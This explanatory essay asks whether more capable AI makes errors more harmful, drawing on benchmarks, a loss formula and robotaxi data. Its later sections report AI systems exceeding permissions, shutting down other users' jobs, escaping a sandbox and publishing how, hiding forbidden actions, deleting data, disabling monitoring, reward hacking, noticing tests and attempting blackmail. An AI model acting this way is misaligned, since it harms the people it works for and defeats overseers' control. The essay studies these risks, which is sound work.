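# Whether more capable AI makes its errors more dangerous, and how errors spread when AI runs critical infrastructure

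## What it means for AI to outperform people at office work

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good deal of office work, such as writing reports, building spreadsheets, answering customers, reviewing contracts and changing software. Most of them run on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to produce new text, code or commands. An agent is such a model connected to tools (a web browser, a file system, a payments program) and allowed to take many steps with little human input.

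A more skilled AI system makes fewer mistakes, which ought to make it safer. But people also give it bigger jobs, connect it to more things and check it less, so a mistake that gets through can do more damage. If the system is pursuing a goal its owners never wanted, its skill also helps it achieve that goal. These risks matter most where AI runs markets, power grids, computer networks or weapons, because one failure there can set off others.

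Claims that AI outperforms people at office work are hard to interpret without a clear definition of "outperform", and the published tests measure something narrower than the word suggests.

### How researchers test office work

The best-known test is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that people carry out mostly on a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with 14 years of experience on average turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work that answers it. In one task, described in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, an independent rerun of the same tasks, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every amplifier,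 microphone and monitor speaker goes, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

The comparison with people covers a subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. A specialist from the same occupation sees the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by a professional and some by models, and ranks them. One comparison takes over an hour. Each model made three attempts at each task and three specialists judged each attempt, and its score is the share of comparisons in which its work won or tied. (Ties count in the model's favour, so 50% is a slightly generous definition of parity.)

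At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had 39% and its older GPT-4o 12.5%. These numbers are noisy, since specialists agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The blinding was also slightly imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

GDPval's bigger limitation is the work it leaves out, including meetings, phone calls, proprietary software, and tasks that depend on things everybody in the office knows but nobody has written down. Its prompts also give the whole context, which real requests rarely do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, dropping hints such as where in the files to find a figure, GPT-5 did worse. A GDPval score therefore measures how good a model's work is when it is given a thorough brief.

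### Where models stand in late 2026

Models passed the professionals on this measure within three months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, won or tied about 71% of the comparisons, the Hindustan Times reported in *GPT 5.2*.

Current figures mostly compare models with other models. Artificial Analysis ranks them by Elo, the chess rating system, and puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, but the ranking includes no human professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's next flagship, lists no GDPval score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal sequel with longer projects. These models are unlikely to do worse than GPT-5.2 on the original tasks, so their win rate there is probably above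 71%, but this is a guess.

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, built from projects that experts had already completed, many of which took days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer with the software that people in the field use, and an automatic check compares its result with the expert's. In June 2026 the strongest system fully passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier and under 10% in the hardest.

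Scores have risen since, but they can't be compared directly with June's because the set of 122 tasks has been revised. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest full-pass rate, 45.9%, and scores 77.4% with partial credit. If a full pass earns full marks, the tasks it failed still earned a bit under 60% on average. Such failures are a problem in an office because a workbook that is 60% right can easily be mistaken for a finished one.

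GPT-6.2 Astra is not on that leaderboard yet. OpenAI reports that it scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, using partial credit for its comparisons on this test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). GPT-6 Astra has 73.1% on the leaderboard, so the new model should score around 78%, slightly above Gemini.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests AI on software work. More than 20 maintainers, who look after open-source software projects, each spent over 40 hours per task writing realistic jobs and grading rules. A model scores well only if a maintainer would accept its change into the project, and it scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. At the launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra had 42.8%. Much of the difficulty comes from requirements the prompt doesn't state. For example, a prompt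 may report a bug in one place when related code has the same bug, and a good contributor fixes both. GDPval's shortened prompts exposed the same weakness a year earlier. Prices have also fallen fast, and companies use capable models more widely when they are cheaper. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, its everyday model, comes within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

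*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models because it was designed before agents were in common use. The paper's own test covers eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model scores 12%, and nearly every model scores zero on the finance and legal tasks. The scores are low partly because the aim was to find tasks that the best models rarely solve, and partly because safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. The 12% therefore reflects the hardest professional work, not everyday office work. Still, the top score is only 15.8% on MBABench 2.0, a test listed by Snorkel AI in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets.

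### Better on average, better than an expert, better at worst

People who say that AI beats humans at office work may mean that it beats the average person in the job, that it beats an expert, or that its worst work is no worse than a person's worst work. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

GDPval is relevant to the claim that AI outperforms experts, because it compares models with experienced professionals. A model that beats them probably also beats the average worker, although the test included no average workers. GDPval provides much less evidence about the worst case.

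A win rate measures how often a system comes out ahead, but not by how much it loses. Suppose an office sends ten letters to clients, and a strict reviewer marks each out of 100. An average employee gets 70 for every letter. An AI system gets 95 for nine of them, but the tenth cites a tax rule that does not exist and gets 5. The AI's average is 86, well above the employee's, but its worst letter is far below anything the employee sent. Against an expert who gets 90 every time, the AI has a 90% win rate, yet its average is lower and its worst letter scores 85 points below any of the expert's.

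Patwardhan and colleagues asked other specialists to rate how bad GPT-5's work was on the tasks where it lost to the professional. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, under 2% of all its work would be catastrophic, assuming none of its winning work was.

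It is hard to judge whether 2% is a lot, because nobody rated the human work in the same way and the study therefore has no figure for how often professionals do something equally bad. GPT-5 is also an old model by now, and the share for current models could be much lower. Ruinous errors are still hard to measure, though. Three attempts at 220 tasks make 660 pieces of work. If a model does something ruinous once in 10,000 jobs, such a test has only about a 6% chance of catching it. A company that runs 10,000 jobs a day would see it about once a day on average. A test of a few hundred tasks therefore provides almost no information about tail risk, the risk of rare outcomes far worse than the average.

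Some newer tests penalize the worst errors more heavily. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments that Artificial Analysis runs, a document gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication, such as an invented citation, even if it meets every other requirement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passes this test more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is progress on a kind of mistake that has embarrassed lawyers, but a pass rate doesn't measure how much harm the failures would have caused.

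### Mistakes, wrong aims and stakes

Nearly all the scores above measure capability, which is how well a system does a task at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently it does the task across repeated attempts and changed conditions. A system can score well on one and poorly on the other, and a few tests are now designed to measure reliability. On a set of spreadsheet questions called AA-AnalystAgent, for instance, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five of its attempts, according to the OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK.

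An error is any output or action that differs from what the people responsible for the system wanted. The definition covers every cause because wrong advice does a client the same harm whether it came from a typing slip or a more unusual fault.

One possible cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues an aim that differs from what its makers or users intended. Misuse is different because a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, as when a fraudster has an agent write fake invoices. The fault then lies with the user, and the system may work exactly as the user wishes.

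Misalignment is easy to confuse with an ordinary mistake. For example, a firm might use an AI agent to pay its bills, and a supplier might send it the same $4,000 invoice by email and by post. The scanner misreads a digit in the invoice number on the paper copy, so the agent treats the copies as two bills and pays both. This is an ordinary mistake, because the agent was correctly trying to pay each bill once but had wrong information.

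In the same firm, managers score the agent on the share of bills it pays within ten days. The finance manager puts one invoice on hold because the goods arrived damaged. On the ninth day the agent pays it anyway, because an unpaid bill would lower its score. The agent has read everything correctly, but the target it is pursuing no longer matches what the firm wants.

In each case, $4,000 left the account that should have stayed there, so the two look the same on a bank statement. They differ in whether better information would have changed the payment. With a clean scan, the agent would have paid the duplicated invoice only once. But it already knew about the damaged goods when it paid for them. An "aim" here is only the result that the system's choices keep pushing towards, which requires neither ill will nor consciousness. In the case of the damaged goods, the firm itself supplied the bad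 aim.

Real cases are less clear than the invoice example. OpenAI tests whether its models go beyond the target they have permission to attack when given a very hard or impossible cybersecurity task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A model that goes beyond its target might have misjudged the boundary or might have been trying to finish the task by any means, and these rates don't show which.

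The stakes of an error are the harm it does if nobody stops it, and they depend mostly on what the system is connected to. The duplicated invoice leads to an awkward phone call and perhaps leaves the firm without its $4,000 for a few weeks. A misread digit of the same kind, in the settings of equipment that protects a power line, could black out a town. Governments class power, payments, communications, transport and defence as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would quickly harm many people. These systems also depend on office work, because people at desks write the software, schedules and settings on which they run.

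Two questions remain. The first is whether a system that errs less often can end up doing more harm, either because of what people entrust to it or because it pursues an aim nobody intended. The second is how errors grow in connected systems, where a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Most of the large recorded failures in such systems came from ordinary automation, meaning programs that follow fixed rules, and how much of that experience applies to AI has to be argued case by case.

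## How a lower error rate can still cause more harm

The harm an AI system does depends on how many decisions it makes, how often it is wrong, how many of its mistakes somebody catches, and how much each remaining mistake costs. Multiplying these together gives the expected loss:

L = N × p × (1 − c) × S

N is the number of decisions, p is the error rate (the share of decisions that are wrong), c is the catch rate (the share of errors that people correct before those errors do harm), and S is the average harm from an error that gets through. L is an average over many months or years, so the harm in a single month can be far greater, especially if the errors share a cause and occur together.

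Suppose an office settles 10,000 insurance claims and gets 4% of them wrong. Reviewers catch three quarters of the 400 errors, and the other 100 cost $1,000 each, so the office loses $100,000. An AI system with a 1% error rate then takes over the same claims with the same reviewers, and the loss drops to $25,000.

The firm is pleased and gives the system 100,000 claims, including larger ones. The reviewers now have ten times as much to read and catch only half of the errors, and an average uncaught error costs $2,000. The loss is now $1,000,000.

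| | Office | AI, same work | AI, more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions (N) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate (c) | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Harm per uncaught error (S) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Uncaught errors | 100 | 25 | 500 |
| Total loss (L) | $100,000 | $25,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Loss per decision | $10 | $2.50 | $10 |

The system makes a quarter as many errors per claim as the office did, but each error costs four times as much on average, so the loss per claim is the same. It loses ten times as much money in total because it handles ten times as many claims.

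### The break-even condition

Let the subscript 0 stand for the office and 1 for the AI system. The AI causes less total harm when N₁p₁(1 − c₁)S₁ is smaller than N₀p₀(1 − c₀)S₀. Rearranging puts the improvement in accuracy on one side and everything that people changed in response on the other:

(N₁ / N₀) × ((1 − c₁) / (1 − c₀)) × (S₁ / S₀) < p₀ / p₁

In the example, the right-hand side is 4 because the AI's error rate is a quarter of the office's. The left-hand side is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, so the AI's total loss is ten times the office's. Comparing losses per decision removes the first ratio, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 on the left-hand side, so the AI and the office lose the same amount per decision.

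With the office's catch rate and stakes, the AI could handle 40,000 claims before its total loss reached $100,000. With the weaker checking and larger claims, its error rate would have to fall to 0.1% for it to handle 100,000 claims with the same loss.

Whether the total or the rate matters depends on what would have happened to the other 90,000 claims. If people in other offices would have settled them at a loss of $10 each, the AI has made nothing worse. If nobody would have looked at them, the losses on those claims are new, and the firm has to weigh them against any benefit from the extra decisions, which the formula leaves out. An insurer with $500,000 in reserve has to care about the total, even though a customer with one claim cares about the rate.

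### Robotaxis and one-for-one replacement

The best evidence that competence lowers harm comes from driving, because miles driven by software mostly replace miles people would have driven, and regulators collect reports of the crashes.

The raw reports are still hard to compare because, until 2025, US rules required robotaxi companies to report any physical contact, while human drivers leave more than half of all crashes unreported. To make them more comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the exposed sensors. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property or during manual driving, and events that weren't really crashes, which cut 1,692 records to 736. Of these, 22% met their standard.

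Sixty-four of those involved driverless cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The cars had covered about 50 million miles, and their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where Teoh works. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

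Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected. Three is a small number to draw conclusions from, but it suggests that the average crash was less severe as well as less frequent.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reported that some critics consider the average human-driven fleet a weak benchmark because it includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that they think beating it mainly demonstrates good automatic braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than a person in a modern car. It matters less for total harm, since robotaxis replace at least some of those old cars and distracted drivers. A more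 serious limit is that the cars have worked mostly in mild weather, and both comparisons exclude freeways.

Totals and rates have also moved in opposite directions. Waymo's recorded crashes in California rose from 304 in 2024 to more than 590 in 2025, according to L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Its crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. (Some of that fall probably comes from the looser reporting rule of June 2025.)

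On Waymo's figures, human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its robotaxis, so robotaxis would need to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replace before total injury crashes rose. Robotaxis do add some miles because they often drive empty, but human taxis also drive empty, and the actual ratio is far below five to one. For the roads and conditions in the data, more competent driving has very likely meant less harm.

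Those conditions are changing as the cars improve. In October 2025, when Waymo was still testing on freeways, a routing error sent a car not cleared for freeway driving onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes this case in a review of 78 serious crashes, most of which other drivers caused. When Waymo's cars did err, they were nearly always too cautious. Stopping, a safe habit on a city street, is dangerous on a freeway, so the same kind of error has a higher S there.

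*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo's recalls in November 2026 covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One dealt with cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other with cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Every Waymo car runs the same software, so one flaw can affect the whole fleet, while a careless human drives only one car.

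### Better systems get harder jobs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the guide for harder climbs and follow to more remote places, and the added danger can more than cancel out the extra care. In the formula's terms, p falls and S rises.

Anthropic has explained how its best-aligned model to date could also carry its greatest alignment risk. That explanation is about wrong aims, but the reasoning applies equally well to ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and noted that people used the model more autonomously than any previous one.

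An incident in the system card shows how access can make a model's errors more harmful. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation job on a shared server. The model shut down all similar jobs other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. A chatbot that misread the same request could only have given bad instructions, and the researcher might have noticed the mistake before typing them in.

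An analogy can't show that the extra danger is larger than the extra care, but research on other safety measures gives the idea some support. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on groups of language models, summarises some of this research. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to compulsory safety devices, such as seatbelts, by driving more aggressively. Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. Wilde's theory would predict something like the $10 tie in the insurance example.

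A seatbelt might tempt a driver to go faster, which would offset some of its benefit. AI may be worse in this respect because greater trust can also lead people to use it far more often. A firm that trusts its claims software can run ten times as many claims through it next month at little extra cost.

### How risky the delegated work is

People in computing jobs mostly aren't handing AI their riskiest tasks, according to *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, by Chawla, Singh and colleagues. They would be if the mountain-guide argument already described office work well. The researchers had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, rate 609 tasks from 27 computing occupations on reward and risk, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Reward is the time or money an expert saves by working with a model, minus the effort of checking it. Risk is the added likelihood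 and severity of harm compared with the expert working alone, so it roughly combines p, c and S.

Average risk varied more across occupations (1.50 to 4.16) than average reward did (2.70 to 4.13). Health informatics specialists and document management specialists had nearly the same reward (3.71 and 3.74), but their risk was 3.58 and 2.69. Security jobs were the riskiest. When a security engineer's job is to monitor a network, a single missed intrusion can do severe damage, and a reviewer may not spot the miss in time.

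Of the 74 high-risk tasks, only one had a high reward. The ten computing tasks that people most often bring to Claude make up most of its computing conversations. None of them is high-risk, and eight combine high reward with medium risk. People currently seem to choose sensibly which tasks to delegate, perhaps because checking risky work cancels out the savings. If better models make people feel less need to check, the apparent reward for delegating risky tasks will rise. The study has no data over time to test this prediction.

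The scores also warrant some caution. Six human experts agreed with 92.6% of the risk ratings they reviewed, but they first saw the models' scores and a summary of the reasons, which probably made them more likely to agree.

Chawla and colleagues also separate honest mistakes, which they expect to decline as models improve, from harm caused by attackers, which may persist or grow. An average error rate is a poor measure of the harm an attacker can cause. If a system mishandles 1% of invoices, a fraudster who discovers which kinds it mishandles can send only those.

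*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) examined reports of actual failures. The study started from 1,256 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news stories. It used GPT-5 to find the workplace incidents and match them to job tasks, which left 214 incidents. It then compared how each system had behaved with how workers who knew the task wanted such a system to behave, using twelve pairs of opposite traits such as "imaginative" and "practical".

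In 179 of the 214 incidents, the system had a trait that workers didn't want, and GPT-5 judged that the incident depended on that trait. The paper calls this "misalignment", using the word more broadly than usual. The most common complaint was that workers needed precision and got something basic. In legal work, the unwanted trait was usually imagination. One South African legal team put non-existent case law into an urgent court filing after using a tool supposedly trained on the country's precedents.

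Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers decided whom to fire mainly by punctuality, with little human feedback, and penalised drivers for traffic and bad weather. Scoring punctuality is a minor design choice when a manager only glances at the scores on a dashboard, but drivers can lose their jobs over it when the system itself does the firing.

The study attributes 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from a survey that asked 197 developers what traits they would want, and they were not the people who built the failed systems. The 83% figure is also hard to interpret because the database contains only failures. If 83% of AI systems that cause no trouble also lack the traits workers want, the mismatch doesn't explain the failures. The cases show how small design choices can lead to serious harm, but not how often this happens.

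*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of workplace agents, ranks erroneous actions as the most common and most severe risk. In a typical case, an agent gives an answer that fits the information it had but is wrong for the situation, and a person acts on it because the agent sounded confident.

### How fast delegation is growing

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks permission before each action, but users can switch this off. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 past sessions in more than 40%. The longest stretches of unattended work (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds.

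Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in, so the permission figures don't simply show a collapse in oversight. Still, among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

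Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, which is acceptable for a draft that somebody will read but not for a payment run.

Most actions delegated to AI agents are still low-stakes. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved less often in complex work, with some human involvement in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of the most complex. Claude made these classifications, some of the actions were probably tests, and Anthropic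 can't see any checking that its customers do afterwards.

### The numbers nobody has

Companies that sell AI can count N, but only for their own products. Even in driving, US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can calculate a rate for Waymo only because it voluntarily publishes its mileage. Benchmarks measure p on well-specified tasks, so they are a poor guide to the error rate on vague everyday work requests. The evidence on S consists of news stories, which favour dramatic failures, and ratings on a scale of 0 to 5, which nobody can convert into dollars.

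The catch rate is the hardest to measure, because an error that nobody catches usually leaves no record. Two reviewers can estimate it by checking the same work separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the errors the first one found, so those 30 are probably about half of the total. That suggests about 60 errors in all, ten of which both reviewers missed. The true number is higher if the reviewers tend to miss the same subtle mistakes.

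None of the studies above has such a figure for office work. Small differences in c matter a lot when it is high. A firm that believes its reviewers catch 99% of errors when they catch 95% will lose five times as much as it expects.

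## The argument that competence makes misalignment more dangerous

An ordinary mistake, such as a scanner misreading an invoice number, gets no harder to find when somebody starts checking invoices. A system with a wrong aim may get around the check, because a reviewer can be an obstacle to that aim, and people value capable systems partly for their ability to get past obstacles. A wrong aim can therefore lower the catch rate in the loss formula as well as raise the harm per error.

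The argument that competence makes this worse has four premises:

1. Competence does not by itself give a system the right aims.
2. A wrong aim does more harm when the system pursuing it is more capable.
3. People give capable systems more freedom.
4. The methods of capable systems are harder to follow.

Someone can accept all four without believing that capable systems have worse aims. Suppose a system pursues a wrong aim on a share q of its tasks and causes average harm H on each of those tasks. The expected harm per task is q × H. Skill, freedom and obscure methods all raise H. If q falls from one task in 1,000 to one in 2,000 while H triples, the expected harm still rises by half. The argument fails if better training cuts q faster than everything else raises H, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

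### A model both better aligned and riskier

In April 2026, Anthropic made a version of this argument about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the company used a mountain-guide comparison to explain how the model could be its best-aligned on essentially every measure and also pose its greatest alignment-related risk.

The company gave three reasons. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a wrong aim or a dangerous misunderstanding, and this one was exceptionally good at cybersecurity. When it uses complex tools, it often picks methods that an average user would not expect, so casual supervision catches fewer problems. And because it usually works well on its own, users have an incentive to watch it less closely.

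Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a locked-down computer and message the researcher. It did both, then published details of the escape on several obscure public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, earlier versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Anthropic found no clear case of this in the final version.

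Anthropic is fairly confident that these were attempts to finish an assigned task by unwanted means, with no hidden goal. In that respect they resemble the case of the agent that paid for damaged goods to protect its score. On every test that separated the model's inclinations from its abilities, even the earlier versions looked safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the notation above, q had fallen and H had risen, though Anthropic calculated neither number.

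Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, call the guide comparison faulty because it treats the risk as a matter of trust between an expert and a client who chose to climb. They think the public is more like the passengers on an airliner, with AI as the engine. They also object that the comparison makes software sound human.

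They are right about who bears the risk, since a climber can stay at home but a bank's customers can't choose which software clears their payments. Anthropic's reasoning still holds if the example is an engine instead of a guide, because a better engine also lets an airline fly heavier planes over longer stretches of ocean. A bigger weakness of the guide comparison is that both guides want their clients to come home, so it explains why skill can make an error more harmful but leaves out wrong aims. A guide paid only for reaching the summit would be a closer match for misalignment.

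### Skill and aims have different sources

The best-known form of the premise about aims is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. He set it out in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Getting better at those things helps a system reach whatever goal it has, just as a chess program that gets stronger still plays to win.

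Some philosophers disagree because they think a sufficiently rational being would recognise what is morally right and act on it. Even if Bostrom is correct, his thesis is only about what is possible. It means we can't assume that a clever enough system will work out the right aims unaided, but how likely it is to have a wrong aim depends on how people train it.

After training a language model to predict text, companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. The scoring rule is a stand-in for what people want, and where the two differ, training strengthens the wrong behaviour. This is usually called reward hacking, which Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, defines as achieving a goal in a way the designers neither wanted nor intended.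 In his example, a trainer wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back.

In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists several sources of wrong aims besides scoring rules. A small bad habit can generalise into a worse one, a set of individually harmless examples can be lopsided, and a model can pick up bad behaviour from the text it first learned from. Anthropic thinks the last of these is the root cause of blackmail attempts by Claude models.

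In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt wrote nine flawed scoring rules for four simulated environments (road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game). They varied how capable the learning system was, for example by enlarging its network or training it for longer. Under five of the nine rules, more capable systems earned higher scores while doing worse at what the researchers wanted. In four cases, performance on the intended goal dropped suddenly.

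One of the traffic simulations had a computer-controlled car joining a motorway from a slip road. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and block it, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast while the cars behind them stood still. Smaller networks were too weak to find this trick, so they merged normally and drove better.

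These were small systems with flaws that the researchers had planted, and under four of the nine rules more capability did no such damage. The experiments show that a hidden flaw in a scoring rule can stay harmless until a system is capable enough to exploit it, so testing a weaker version before releasing a stronger one can miss the problem.

Companies often score a language model's answers with a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) compared such scores with a "true" measure of quality. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a scoring model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) in place of human judgement. They trained smaller scoring models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters,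 to imitate it, and optimised a language model to score well on these imitations.

The imitation's score kept climbing, while true quality rose for a while and then fell. When the optimisation consisted of generating many answers and keeping the one with the best score, quality followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from the originals, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast flaws in the scoring reduce the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting level at d = 10. Beyond that point the optimised answers are worse than the original ones, even though their score has kept rising.

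A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between score and true quality was about the same for both. This counts against a simple version of the argument, in which any more capable system exploits a flawed score more. The damage in this experiment came from the amount of optimisation, and AI companies now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022.

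Reward hacking has since turned up in the training of the most advanced models. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, described below, OpenAI says that cheating rose over the training runs that produced the models involved. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the setup, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI has closed the vast majority of the shortcuts it has observed, but some still get through as the tasks become more complex. It adds that people often want an agent to find clever shortcuts, so acceptable ones are hard to distinguish from cheating during training.

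### What better alignment scores show

One objection to this argument is that companies have been getting better at training aims as well as skill. The clearest example is OpenAI's test of attacks outside the assigned target, where the rate fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for the more capable GPT-6 Astra. If misalignment can fall that fast, competence and good aims seem to be improving together.

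The test is better than a sceptic might expect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the researchers picked their hardest hacking exercises, including impossible ones, and added two nearby services that the model had no permission to touch. They wrote the test after the Hugging Face incident and didn't build training exercises to match it, though training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other settings. Astra's restraint therefore seems to have carried over to a situation it hadn't been trained on.

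A score of zero doesn't rule out rare failures, and neither does a test of a few hundred office tasks. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got a different result from the same model. Its researchers put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

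The gap between 12% and 0.4% suggests that much of the problem comes from rules that people leave unstated. OpenAI similarly concludes that its coding agents tend to assume anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. The same weakness appeared in office tests when prompts left out requirements that a good colleague would have guessed, and it is more dangerous in an agent that can break into computers.

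OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's coding work and compared what the two models did next. Serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off a monitoring system, appeared in 73 tasks (0.135%) with GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 (0.063%) with Astra. At these rates, Astra would seriously misbehave in as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol if it were given a little over twice as many.

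Models also sometimes notice that they are being tested, which complicates the comparison. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases, so noticing the tests probably doesn't explain the improvement. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as its words, and found signs that it had noticed a test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

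Short tests also miss behaviour that takes time to appear. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early Mythos Preview before letting its staff use it widely, and the most worrying incidents came afterwards. The company acknowledges that it struggles to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where these incidents occurred, in its automated tests. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos Preview didn't start sabotage on its own, but when researchers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it carried on at least twice as often as earlier models.

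Better scores are good evidence that q has fallen in the situations people thought to test, but much weaker evidence about situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI ran into one of those in July 2026.

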